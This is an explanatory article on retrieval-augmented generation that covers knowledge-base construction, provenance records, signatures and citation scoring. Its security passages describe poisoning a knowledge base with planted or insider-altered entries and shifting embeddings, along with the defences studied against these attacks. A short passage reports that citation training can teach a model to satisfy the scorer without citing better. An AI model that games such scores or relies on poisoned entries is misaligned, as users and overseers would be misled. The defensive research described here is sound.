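# Tracing, correcting and protecting the facts in a language model's external knowledge base

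## How a language model reads from an external knowledge base

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its developers train it on a very large collection of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit that text well. This training encodes many facts in the weights. Many deployed models also draw facts from an external store, which may hold documents, database records or saved memories. The model reads from the store when it answers, and people can change the store's contents without retraining the model. Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

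An online shop might run a support assistant this way, with its help pages as the knowledge base. One page gives customers 30 days to ask for a refund. When a customer asks about returns, a search component finds the relevant passage, the software gives it to the model with the question, and the model answers "30 days". If the shop later extends the period to 60 days, an employee edits the help page, and the assistant should then answer "60 days" without any change to the model.

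### Why the weights go out of date

Developers typically train a model once (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, *Bring Your Own Knowledge*, 2025), so the knowledge in its weights ends at a cutoff date. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Anthropic released that model on 1 September 2026 with a cutoff of June 2026, and does not plan to retire it before September 2027, when its built-in knowledge will be more than a year old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026 as that model's cutoff. The gap between each model's cutoff and the current date is short at release and then grows. A later cutoff also does not add information that was never public, such as a price list that a company never published.

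Researchers call what a model can state from its weights alone its parametric memory. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of BERT, an earlier model, which correctly fills in "pound" as the missing word in a sentence about the United Kingdom's currency. That fact is stored somewhere in BERT's weights, not as a separate record. The paper points out that a network must be larger to hold more facts, and that it is hard to determine which facts it holds and where. The weights therefore contain no refund rule that an employee of the shop could open and correct.

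Developers can still alter the weights after training, and Wang and colleagues compare two ways of doing so with retrieval. Continual learning trains the model further on new text. It can absorb a lot of material, but it takes much computation, gives little control over single facts and can overwrite what the model learned before. Model editing adjusts selected weights to change the answer to one question without changing unrelated answers. It is precise and takes little computation, but it does not extend to large bodies of text. Both methods need access to the weights, which a shop that rents its model over the internet does not have. According to Wang and colleagues, only retrieval handles large volumes of text, controls single facts, keeps computation low and also works without access to the weights. They do not say it can teach a model a new language or a user's preferences.

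### Writing to the store

A document passes through four steps on its way in: collecting, splitting, embedding and indexing.

Somebody first decides what belongs in the knowledge base. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* and used a single copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. The shop would include its help pages, and perhaps its product manuals and old support tickets.

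Software then cuts each document into passages. Each passage is an entry, the unit that a search can return. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, while Guu and colleagues cut a copy from the same month into about 13 million somewhat longer ones. A short passage isolates a fact but can lose the sentence that explains which products or countries it covers, while a long one includes irrelevant text. Overlapping the passages makes it less likely that a cut will separate a fact from its context. By default, OpenAI splits files into passages of up to 800 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), with an overlap of 400 tokens. At those settings, nearly every word of a long document lies in two entries, so a refund rule in the middle of a long policy document is stored twice even if nobody has copied it.

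Next, an encoder turns each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The encoder is a neural network separate from the one that writes answers. A good encoder gives similar lists to "Refunds within 30 days" and "you have a month to send it back", even though they share no words. An older version of OpenAI's file search used 256 numbers per passage.

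The last part is the index, a data structure for finding near neighbours quickly, since comparing a question with 21 million entries one at a time would be slow. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, used FAISS, an open-source search library, to group 103 million embeddings into 4,096 clusters, and each search looked in only 32 of them. This is faster, but a search can miss a close entry in a neighbouring cluster that it didn't search.

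An embedding is useful only with the encoder that produced it, or one trained to match it. Guu and colleagues kept adjusting their encoder during training, so they had to recompute the embeddings of the whole collection about every 500 training steps. When they refreshed the embeddings 30 times less often, the share of test questions answered correctly fell from 38.2% to 28.7%, even though the stored text was the same.

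### Reading from the store

When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into an embedding too. The retriever, the component that selects entries, then scores entries by how close they lie to the question. A common score is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of an entry. The top of the fraction is the inner product, found by multiplying the two lists of numbers position by position and adding up the results. If we treat the lists as arrows in space, dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. The score is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.

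Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose the question "How long do I have to get my money back?" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the shop's knowledge base holds four entries.

| Entry | Embedding | Inner product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds within 30 days of delivery | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Returned goods need their original packaging | (1.6, 0, 1.2) | 1.28 | 0.64 |
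| Delivery takes three to five days | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Vacancies in the warehouse | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The retriever returns the k entries with the highest scores, called the top k. With k = 2, the model gets the refund rule and the packaging rule. With k = 1, the entry it gets depends on the choice of score. The packaging entry's embedding has length 2, while the others have length 1. Because the inner product increases with length, a retriever that ranked by it would return only the packaging rule, and the model would not get the refund period. Lewis and colleagues ranked by inner product, and Khandelwal and colleagues by straight-line distance. If the encoder scales every embedding to length 1, all of these scores give the same order.

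Replacing "30" with "60" in the first entry leaves the sentence's topic the same, so its embedding and score will very likely barely change. The retriever measures how close an entry is to the question, regardless of whether the entry is true.

Commercial systems do more at this step. OpenAI's file search rewrites the question, splits a complicated one into several searches, runs a keyword search alongside the embedding search and reranks the results before passing them to the model. According to OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide, developers can also set a minimum score and the weight of each kind of search. Keyword search is still useful for some tasks. Lewis and colleagues replaced their learned retriever with BM25, a classic method that ranks texts by shared words. It did much worse on questions that people had typed into Google, with 31.8% correct against 44.0%, but slightly better on checking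 factual claims, which tend to depend on names, with 75.1% against 74.5%.

The software then combines the operator's instructions, the retrieved entries and the question into the context, the text the model receives when it answers. Selecting entries is still useful even though contexts have grown large. GPT-6 Astra accepts 922,000 tokens of input, enough for more than a thousand passages of 800 tokens, but not for the 21 million passages of Wikipedia. At OpenAI's list prices, filling that space costs about 18 dollars per question, compared with 8 cents for ten passages. More passages also don't always improve accuracy, which peaked at ten in one of the two designs that Lewis and colleagues tested.

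Finally, the model generates the answer from both the context and its parametric memory. Lewis and colleagues found evidence of both. On one question set, their system gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained it. When it wrote about Ernest Hemingway, it used the retrieved passage to begin a book title, but could then complete *The Sun Also Rises* from its weights. A right answer is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge base supplied it. The shop's assistant might well answer "30 days" even with an empty knowledge base, because 30 days is a common refund period.

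### Where the technique came from

The present form of the technique took shape in three papers that appeared within seven months. In late 2019 Khandelwal and colleagues took a finished language model and attached a store to it without changing a single weight. They called the result kNN-LM, for "k nearest neighbours". Its store held one item for every word of the training text: an embedding of the words that came before, paired with the word that followed. To predict the next word, the system fetched the 1,024 nearest items, turned the words attached to them into a prediction, and mixed that with the model's own:

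p(y | x) = λ p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x)

Here x is the text so far, y is a candidate for the next word, and λ is the weight given to the store. A λ of 0.25 worked best on Wikipedia text, where the store lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error on unseen text, from 18.65 to 16.12. The gain came largely from rare patterns such as names and facts. When Khandelwal and colleagues gave a model trained on Wikipedia a store made from books, its perplexity on books fell from 34.84 to 20.47, so changing the store changed which text the system predicted well. But the items in the store were single words filed under lists of numbers, which no employee could sensibly read or correct.

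REALM (February 2020) stored ordinary passages of text. Guu and colleagues trained the retriever and the model together on sentences with missing words. Training raised a passage's score whenever the passage made the missing word easier to predict than expected. REALM beat earlier systems by 4 to 16 percentage points on three sets of questions, though it could only copy its answer from a passage.

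Lewis and colleagues removed that restriction in May 2020 by joining the retriever to a model that writes freely. In the simpler of their designs, the model reads each retrieved passage z separately, and the system adds up the results:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z), summed over the top k passages

The first factor is the retriever's weight for the passage, and the second is the probability of answer y given the question x and that passage. Each passage therefore makes a separate contribution to the answer's probability. A system that puts all its passages into one context does not separate their contributions, which makes it harder to tell where an answer came from. Lewis and colleagues also stressed that a store of plain text is "human-readable" and "human-writable", and they showed that swapping one index for another changed the system's answers about world leaders. *To Memorize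 or to Retrieve* (2026) follows this line of work to RETRO, which used a large store in place of a larger model, and Atlas, which lets developers update the store independently of the model.

### Who can write to the store

The people who can write to a "human-writable" knowledge base, and so introduce errors, differ greatly from one kind of store to another. Lewis and colleagues themselves cautioned that Wikipedia, or any other outside source, will probably never be entirely factual.

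The owner's staff nominally decide what goes into a document collection, but it often takes in a regular flow of text from other people. If the shop adds its support tickets, customers write part of the collection, and if it adds manuals, its suppliers do too.

Anyone can publish a page on the live web. OpenAI offers web search and file search as separate tools for GPT-6 Astra, and if a shop turns on web search, text written by strangers can enter its assistant's context. The shop can restrict which sites the search uses, but it cannot edit what those sites publish.

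A structured database holds records with named fields, such as a refund period of 30, and the software fetches a field with an exact query instead of comparing embeddings. It usually has the narrowest write access, since only certain employees and programs can change it. Even so, a field for reviews or delivery notes contains whatever a customer typed.

An assistant's saved memories are unusual because the assistant writes them itself. They are notes from one conversation that it keeps for later ones. Anthropic, for instance, lists a memory tool among the features of Claude Fable 5. The user can ask the assistant to remember something, but text from a web page or email in the conversation can also end up in the notes, even if whoever wrote it never had access to the account.

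### One refund, 45 days after delivery

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on day 45 and the assistant refuses, saying the limit is 30 days. The rule may be in two overlapping passages and an old manual, or the model may have supplied the figure from its weights, so the source can't be identified from the answer alone. A citation identifies the source only if the cited passage both supports the claim and influenced it. Researchers measure support and influence separately.

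Even if the shop had already moved to 60 days, the customer could still have received the old answer, because editing the help page has no effect on the assistant until the software has split, embedded and indexed the new text. Even then, the old entry may remain beside the new one, with practically the same score.

Someone outside the shop who gains access to the knowledge base could plant an entry with a false refund period. Researchers call this a poisoned entry. The retriever would score it by its closeness to the question, just as it scores the true entry.

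## Recording where each entry came from and when it holds

Suppose an index holds only passages and their embeddings. An employee who finds "Refunds within 30 days of delivery" in it can't tell whether the passage came from last year's help page, an old manual or a customer's ticket, or whether the rule still applies. Most of this information is available when the software takes in the document, but it is lost unless the software records it then. Engineers call this record provenance metadata.

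### A record for each version of the refund rule

Suppose the shop's 60-day rule took effect on 1 June 2026, and an employee updated the help page three days later. The table shows the record for each version after the update. H1 and H2 stand for hashes, short fingerprints computed from the text.

| Field | 30-day entry | 60-day entry |
|---|---|---|
| Entry identifier | refund-017 | refund-042 |
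| Text | Refunds within 30 days of delivery | Refunds within 60 days of delivery |
| Source identifier | Help page "Returns" | Help page "Returns" |
| Author | M. Ortiz, customer service | M. Ortiz, customer service |
| Document version | 3 | 4 |
| Position in source | Characters 212–245 | Characters 212–245 |
| Content hash | H1 | H2 |
| Processing steps | Web page to plain text, split, embedded with encoder A | Web page to plain text, split, embedded with encoder A |
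| Access rights | Public may read, customer service may edit | Public may read, customer service may edit |
| Time of storage | 3 March 2025, 09:10 | 4 June 2026, 14:25 |
| Validity interval | Requests from 1 March 2025 to 31 May 2026 | Requests from 1 June 2026, no end date |
| Replaces | – | refund-017 |

The source, version and position identify the exact sentence an entry came from. The processing steps matter when software caused the error, for example when a file converter dropped a digit. The access rights must stay attached to the entry, or the assistant may show a customer an internal document. The last field lets software find the entry to retire.

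The entry also has to specify which event's date must fall within the validity interval. For example, a customer receives a parcel on 20 May and asks for a refund on 4 July, 45 days later. If the new rule covers requests made from 1 June, the shop owes the refund. If it covers only deliveries from 1 June, the refusal was correct.

These records are most useful if employees can search them by passage and by source. In *RAGtrap*, Kapelinski and Kreutz write a signed provenance entry for every passage when it enters the store, and index the entries by source and by content hash. An employee can then trace a suspicious passage to its source, or find every passage that a compromised source supplied.

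### Valid time and recorded time

Database designers distinguish valid time, when a fact holds in the world, from recorded time (or transaction time), when the database contained it. The shop's two times differ by three days. On 2 June 2026, the 60-day rule was in force, but the knowledge base still held only the 30-day entry. An employee investigating a complaint from that day needs to know the rule in force to establish that the customer got the wrong period, and the entry held to see that the assistant was reading stale information, so there is no need to suspect tampering.

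Keeping both times takes some care. In March 2025 nobody knew when the 30-day rule would end, so its interval had no end date. If the employee simply overwrites that field in June 2026, the store loses the fact that the rule still looked open-ended on 2 June. A database that tracks both times adds a row instead:

| Entry | Rule valid | Row current in the database |
|---|---|---|
| refund-017 | From 1 March 2025, no end date | 3 March 2025 to 4 June 2026 |
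| refund-017 | 1 March 2025 to 31 May 2026 | From 4 June 2026 |

An entry can also be stored before it takes effect. If the employee had stored the new rule on 20 May, it would have been the newest entry for twelve days before it applied, and any retriever that prefers recent entries would have favored it too early.

### Why-, where- and how-provenance

Database theory has three different notions of where a result came from. Suppose the assistant works out that the last day to return an order delivered on 10 June 2026 is 9 August. To do this, it needs the order record, o, and the refund period, which appears both on the help page, p₁, and in a product manual, p₂.

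Why-provenance lists the sets of records that are each enough to produce the result, which here are {o, p₁} and {o, p₂}. Where-provenance identifies the place a value was copied from. The figure 60 was copied from a particular position in the help page or the manual, but "9 August" has no where-provenance because the software calculated it.

How-provenance keeps the whole derivation as a formula, with multiplication for records used together and addition for alternatives:

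o × (p₁ + p₂) = o × p₁ + o × p₂

We can evaluate this formula later for different purposes. Setting p₂ to 0 and the rest to 1 shows what happens if the shop deletes the manual. The result is 1, so the answer still has support. If the help page is also set to 0, the result is 0 and the answer must be removed. To estimate trust, we can replace multiplication with taking the lower value and addition with taking the higher. If the order record has trust 0.9, the help page 0.8 and the manual 0.3, the answer gets 0.8. *PAGR* (Wang and Wu, 2026), a mathematical design for retrieval from linked facts, uses formulas of this kind because they record the derivation without fixing how confidence is scored.

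A database can compute all this exactly because it carries out defined operations on defined records, which a language model reading a context does not do. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) offers an approximation close to why-provenance by finding a small set of sentences that still yields the same answer, but no longer does if any sentence is removed. Asking a model which sentences contributed to the answer is a more obvious method, but roughly half of the provenance it produced in the paper's tests was not verifiable.

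### How splitting, summarising and merging lose origin

A document's title, date and author usually appear at the top, so a passage taken from the middle contains none of them. The solution is to copy the document's record onto every passage. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026), a defence designed for government assistants, does this with trust labels. Each passage inherits its document's label, and each embedding inherits its passage's label.

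Summaries are harder to trace because their wording may not appear in any source. A model that condenses both versions of the help page might write "Customers have 30 to 60 days to return goods", which appears in neither version and was never true. The sentence's hash matches no source, and there is no source position to record for it. Wang and Wu sort statements into base facts, derived facts and hypotheses. A source directly supports a base fact. A derived fact follows from base facts by declared rules, and its derivation can be checked. Hypotheses include anything a language model proposes, so the summary is a hypothesis, and no similarity or confidence score can promote it to a fact. The software should at least store the identifiers of every entry the model was given, though that list does not show which entry produced which words.

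When entries are merged, the loss of origin is harder to notice. If the help page and the manual contain the same sentence, software that removes duplicates may keep one copy and discard the other's record. When the shop later withdraws the page whose record survived, it will delete an entry that the manual still supports. A merged entry therefore needs a list of origins. Patil gives combined text the label of its least trusted part, so a context with nine official pages and one public comment is treated as a public comment. This rule is cautious, and Patil proves that a label can never become more trusted as text moves through the system. But the label doesn't identify which entry lowered it, so the list of identifiers is still necessary.

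### Hashes and signatures, step by step

All of this depends on the record and the text staying unchanged. A hash function turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, gives 64 characters. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, and adding a full stop to the sentence changes that to ef537f25. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different texts with the same hash. To check an entry, software computes the hash of the stored text again and compares it with the recorded hash.

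Even differences that no reader would notice change the hash, so the software standardises the text before hashing it. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) standardises how accented and similar characters are encoded. Patil strips invisible characters and hidden layers, and blocks a document if they make up more than 20% of it.

A hash alone doesn't protect against someone who can also edit the record, since they can change the text and then replace the hash. A digital signature addresses this with a private key that makes signatures and a public key that checks them. RSA, an older scheme, can be illustrated with small numbers. Suppose Ortiz publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret, and the hash of the refund page, shrunk for the example, is 4.

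1. To sign, Ortiz's software raises 4 to the power 7 and takes the remainder after dividing by 33. Since 4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16, the signature is 16.
2. To verify, anyone raises the signature to the published power 3 and divides by 33 again. Since 16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4, the remainder is 4.
3. The verifier hashes the page as it is now. If the hash is 4, the signature holds. If someone has edited the page and the hash is now 5, it fails.

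Anyone could find the 7 with numbers this small, so real RSA keys have hundreds of digits. Wanger uses Ed25519, a newer scheme that uses different arithmetic but also pairs a private key with a public one. With either scheme, the verifier needs a trustworthy list of which public key belongs to whom.

The signature should cover the metadata as well as the text. Otherwise, an attacker could extend the validity of an entry such as "Refunds within 30 days" by ten years without invalidating the signature.

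### Systems that sign or register entries

Researchers have paid little attention to this part of the problem. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 42 papers whose main attack corrupts the knowledge base before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers they collected describe a defence that acts first on the integrity, provenance or repair of the knowledge base.

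The best-known provenance standard, C2PA (from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), comes from outside the field. It attaches signed manifests to images, video and audio. Each manifest links a file to the device that captured it, its editing history and the people or organisations claiming it. Patil applies the idea to text. Each document has an attestation with its content hash, source, trust level, key, timestamp and signature, and the system rejects unsigned or wrongly signed documents before they reach the index. The signature covers the hash, source and timestamp but not the trust level, which therefore needs separate protection.

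Wanger signs embeddings as well. The paper is mainly about insiders who smuggle data out of a company by hiding it in embeddings, but the same weakness would let someone move an entry in the search results without changing its text. Two standard anomaly detectors did no better than chance at detecting small rotations of the embeddings, even on collections of more than 10,000 passages. Wanger's VectorPin hashes the source text and the embedding separately, puts both hashes in a record with the encoder's name and the time, and signs the record. A failed check then shows whether the text, the embedding or the encoder differs. None of the seven vector databases and libraries that Wanger surveyed has such a check built in. Wanger tested the attacks at length, but supports VectorPin only with unit tests and the argument that changing an embedding changes its hash. That argument is sound for alterations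 made after signing. However, a database that keeps only a compressed version of the embedding would also fail the check, even without an attacker.

Proof-Carrying Answers, a protocol that Shukla and Joshi published in 2025, checks entries when the system answers a question. According to *TrustRAG* (Liu, Che and Li, 2026), the protocol attaches a signature and a Merkle proof to every retrieved passage, and lets a claim into the answer only if all its supporting passages pass. Otherwise the system abstains. With Merkle proofs, the publisher doesn't have to sign each passage separately. For four entries, software hashes each one, hashes the results in pairs, and hashes the two pair hashes into a single root, which the publisher signs. To check entry 2, a verifier can rebuild the root from that entry, the hash of entry 1, and the hash of the pair 3 and 4. For one of Wikipedia's 21 million passages,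 25 such hashes are enough. The root covers one snapshot of the collection, so each correction requires a new root. An old entry still verifies against the old root unless the system rejects outdated roots.

Two further designs use a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold copies of. Each block contains the hash of the one before, so a change to an old block is evident. In *D-RAG*, by Andersen, Avalos and colleagues, each subject has a community of experts. A member proposes new data with its sources, and the others check the data against the sources and vote in secret. If at least 70% approve, the data enters the database and a new block records the hashes of the data and the sources. The experiments measured how well ChatGPT ranked documents for six aerodynamics questions and how long the protocol ran. When participants worked one after another, it took about two minutes per query with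 20 participants and five with 100, of which the hidden voting took less than 0.6 seconds. The experiments did not include planted documents.

Liu and colleagues' TrustRAG, which is unrelated to an earlier defence of the same name, registers each document's identifier, content hash, embedding hash and owner on a blockchain. Experts then score the document in secret, and its credibility is their total score divided by the highest possible total. For example, five scores of 8, 9, 7, 10 and 6 out of 10 give a credibility of 40/50, or 0.8. The system combines credibility with similarity to rank entries. The tests measured only the system's overhead, not whether the scores improve answers or keep out false documents. Proving that a vote was valid took up to 1.6 seconds with the faster of two methods, and counting 100 votes took about 1.1 seconds.

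### What a valid signature leaves open

Patil tested signatures against planted documents, using 500 Wikipedia passages, 200 questions and 63 attack documents. The table compares attack success with no defence and with only the check on documents entering the knowledge base, which tests signatures and removes hidden text.

| Attack | No defence | Entrance check only |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider adds unsigned documents | 13.0% | 0% |
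| Outsider forges signatures | 8.0% | 0% |
| Hidden text in a validly signed file | 8.5% | 0% |
| Insider signs false documents | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Insider with a valid key adapts to the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% |

The check made no difference against insiders, as expected, because their signatures are valid. The zeros for unsigned and forged documents are weaker evidence than they seem. Patil simulated the signatures and assumed that outsiders could not produce valid ones, so the test confirms that the software rejects bad signatures but doesn't show that a real agency would keep its keys safe. Patil also did not run the whole process through a deployed language model.

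In another test, an insider altered one number in each of 20 documents already in the store, for instance changing 1788 to 1789. Even Patil's full system, which also compares new documents with trusted ones, missed these edits, and the attack succeeded 17.5% of the time. The altered passages had an average similarity of 0.9964 to the originals. Recomputing the hashes of stored entries would expose such edits, and Wanger recommends doing this nightly or hourly. It works as long as the insider cannot sign a new record for the altered text.

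Rechecking the hashes of a signed statement doesn't show whether it is true. If Ortiz mistypes the new period as 6 days and signs the page, every hash still matches. In *Beyond the Document*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) package reports with their evidence and signatures. They recomputed the hashes of four packages and found that they matched, but point out that this establishes neither the signer's identity nor the accuracy of the contents. An expert vote adds a second opinion, but Liu and colleagues state that a high score means experts endorsed a statement, not that it is true.

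A signature also doesn't expire when the fact it covers does. Patil's attestation and Wanger's record each have a single timestamp, and the TrustRAG registration lists no date. None of the three has a field for a validity interval, although the shop could put one in the optional fields that VectorPin signs. Without it, the signed 30-day entry passes every check in July 2026, as it did in May.

A signature also doesn't guarantee that the model used the entry. The assistant may have the correctly signed 60-day rule in its context and still answer "30 days" from its weights.

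## How answers cite their sources, and how citations are scored

When the shop's assistant tells a customer "You have 60 days to ask for a refund", it can add a link to the help page. The link leads to an entry, whose record gives a version, an author and a validity interval. None of this helps the customer if the help page doesn't support the sentence. Researchers have measured support more than any other property of citations, and several ways of attaching links are intended to ensure it.

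### What counts as support

The usual definition of attribution, "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A sentence s, stated at time t, is attributable to a set of source passages P if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s".

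A sentence must make sense on its own before an annotator can apply the test. In one of their examples, a system answers a question about George Harrison with "he was 25 years old". The annotator expands this to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A Wikipedia paragraph gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, so the sentence passes, although the paragraph never gives his age. Similarly, the shop's help page and a customer's order record can together support "You can ask for a refund until 9 August" even if neither contains that date.

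The test becomes less clear when the listener has to add assumptions. Suppose a source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films. It supports the statement "The full run-time of 'The Lord of the Rings' trilogy is 558 minutes" only if the listener knows that these films make up the trilogy and accepts that the statement refers to the theatrical versions.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source out of their definition of attribution, so an answer drawn from a stale entry can be fully attributable. For example, the statement "According to version 3 of the help page, customers have 30 days" is still correct in July 2026, even if version 3 is out of date.

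### Recall and precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) turned the test into two scores in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Their benchmark, ALCE, has 3,000 questions in three sets. Citation recall is the share of sentences that are fully supported by their cited passages, read together. A sentence without a citation scores 0. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentence.

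Suppose the assistant writes four sentences, with five citations, about an order delivered on 10 June 2026.

| Sentence | Cited entries | Full support? |
|---|---|---|
| You can ask for a refund within 60 days of delivery | Help page | Yes |
| For your order, that means until 9 August | Order record, help page | Yes, together |
| The goods need their original packaging | Packaging rule | Yes |
| You will have your money within five days | Delivery times | No |

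The entries fully support three of the four sentences, so recall is 3/4. Of the five citations, only the one on the last sentence fails, so precision is 4/5.

The second sentence needs a rule for citations that aren't sufficient on their own. ALCE gives a citation 0 if its sentence isn't fully supported. It also gives 0 if the cited passage can't support the sentence alone but the other cited passages can. The order record can't establish the date of 9 August alone, but neither can the help page, so the citation to the order record counts.

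If the assistant removed the link from the last sentence, precision would rise to 4/4 and recall would stay at 3/4, but the customer would be no better informed. An answer can also get almost perfect scores by copying the top passage and citing it, so ALCE also scores fluency and correctness.

### Markers written with the answer, and markers added later

In the simplest method, the software numbers the retrieved passages and the model writes those numbers into its answer. Gao and colleagues gave the early 2023 version of ChatGPT five passages, an instruction and two worked examples. On ambiguous factual questions answered from Wikipedia, citation recall was 73.6% and citation precision was 72.5%. Recall fell to 51.1% on open "how" and "why" questions answered from a collection of 899 million web passages.

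Software can reject any citation marker whose number isn't on the list of entries in the context. This guarantees that the marker refers to an entry, but not that the entry supports the sentence. Systems that write out web addresses may lack this check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that such systems made up 3% to 13% of the addresses they cited.

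The software can also look for sources after the model has answered from its weights. Gao and colleagues had a retriever attach the closest of 100 passages to each finished sentence. On the Wikipedia questions, the answers were nearly as correct as before (38.3% against 40.4%), but citation recall fell to 26.7%. They found many correct sentences that resembled none of the retrieved passages. This method guarantees only that the cited entry exists and is the nearest one found. The old 30-day rule would be among the entries nearest to a sentence about 60 days, so it could be cited as the source.

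A second pass seems to work better when the answer already has citation markers. In *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024), refining the citations after writing raised the citation precision of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo by 14.7 points to 39.5%. Recall rose by only 0.4 points, to 23.7%, so the second pass probably did more to remove poor citations than to find missing support.

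### Training a model to cite

Developers can also train models to cite better. Two 2024 papers, *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* and *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, do this and measure the results with ALCE's scores. The benefit depends on how well the model cites without the training. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* compares models that saw examples in the prompt with models that received further training, using the refining pass for both. Recall rose from 28.3% with examples to 48.3% with training for Llama 2 7B, a small open model, but only from 45.3% to 48.2% for Mistral 7B. All four trained models scored within a point of each other.

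Training makes good citations more frequent, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular citation is good. It can also teach a model to write whatever the scorer accepts. Gao and colleagues illustrated this risk in a simpler experiment, where they generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall score. On the answers that people also judged, the automatic score rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, while the human score rose about half as much, from 74.7% to 79.3%.

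Citation scores also depend on how much support the scorer requires. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents, uses a language model to judge citation precision and instructs it to accept a passage that supports "some key points" of a statement. By that standard, the help page would be an acceptable source for "You have 60 days and we pay the return postage", even if the shop charges for postage. Rewarding only correct final answers doesn't solve the problem, since *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) found that this left citations no more faithful than before.

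### Quotations and figures that software can check

When an answer quotes a source exactly, the model can return the position of the passage in the stored entry instead of typing out the quotation, and software then copies the words from there. The quotation is then identical to the stored text, and a content hash can confirm that the text hasn't changed since the software stored it. But the software doesn't check the sentence around the quotation. If the help page contains "Until 31 May 2026, customers could ask for a refund within 30 days", an assistant could accurately quote "a refund within 30 days" and mislead customers into thinking the policy still applies.

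Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, applies a mechanical check to figures.

1. The retriever returns structured records. Each has an identifier, a value and a unit, along with what the value measures, for whom and when.
2. The model writes each figure inside a tag that contains the record's identifier.
3. The display software looks up the record and compares the two values under a stated policy. The policy may demand exact equality, or allow rounding, equivalent forms such as "K" for thousand, or a margin for figures introduced with "about".
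4. A figure that matches gets a visible mark. One that fails gets a warning, and an untagged figure gets nothing.

The display software computes the mark from the records, so the model can't produce the mark by writing a tick or the word "verified" beside a number. Solatorio proves that no figure can receive the mark without a matching record.

How useful the mark is depends on the policy for comparing figures. In Solatorio's demonstration, the World Bank's figure for economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 is 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69%, and the exact policy produced a warning. Looser policies can accept wrong figures. The paper opens with "6%" as an example of a wrong figure where the official one is 5.7%, but in a later example 6 passes under rounding to whole numbers. The rule as written rounds both values before comparing them, so 6.4 would also pass.

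The check also covers only the number. If the assistant wrote "Delivery takes 60 days" and tagged the 60 with the refund record, the values would match and the mark would appear. The mark would also appear beside "30 days" if that figure came from an outdated record. The protocol currently doesn't cover calculated values, such as the date of 9 August. How much it covers in practice depends on how reliably models add the tags. Solatorio mentions early experiments with "reasonable recall" but gives no figures.

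### Scoring by entailment model, and its errors

Having people apply the "According to P" test to ordinary sentences is slow and expensive, so ALCE uses an entailment model, a neural network that receives two texts and outputs 1 if the second follows from the first, and 0 otherwise. The first text is all the passages cited for a sentence, joined together, and the second is the sentence. To compute precision, ALCE repeats the test with each citation alone and with each citation removed.

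The model's verdicts matched human judgements 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. The average scores were much closer. For ChatGPT's answers to the Wikipedia questions, recall was 74.7% by human judgement and 75.3% by the model's, presumably because errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. The score is therefore good enough to rank systems, although about one in seven recall verdicts on individual sentences is wrong.

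Other errors all lower the score. An entailment model that outputs only 0 or 1 can't register partial support. Suppose a sentence gives both the refund period and the packaging rule, one cited page contains both, and a second contains only the packaging rule. The second page can't support the whole sentence alone, and the first supports it without the second, so ALCE counts the second citation as irrelevant. Human annotators, who had a "partially supports" option, could accept it. Such scoring choices can change a result substantially. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* scored the same gpt-3.5-turbo outputs at 39.5% precision under ALCE's rules and 72.3% under its own revised metric.

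### Audits of search assistants and research agents

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) was an early audit of commercial products. In February and March 2023, the team put 1,450 questions to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, and 34 annotators judged the answers. Citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence, a measure called citation precision. Precision fell as perceived usefulness rose, with a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues suspected that some systems copied closely from web pages, which kept their citations accurate but filled the answers with irrelevant text. These figures describe products from early 2023 and are out of date.

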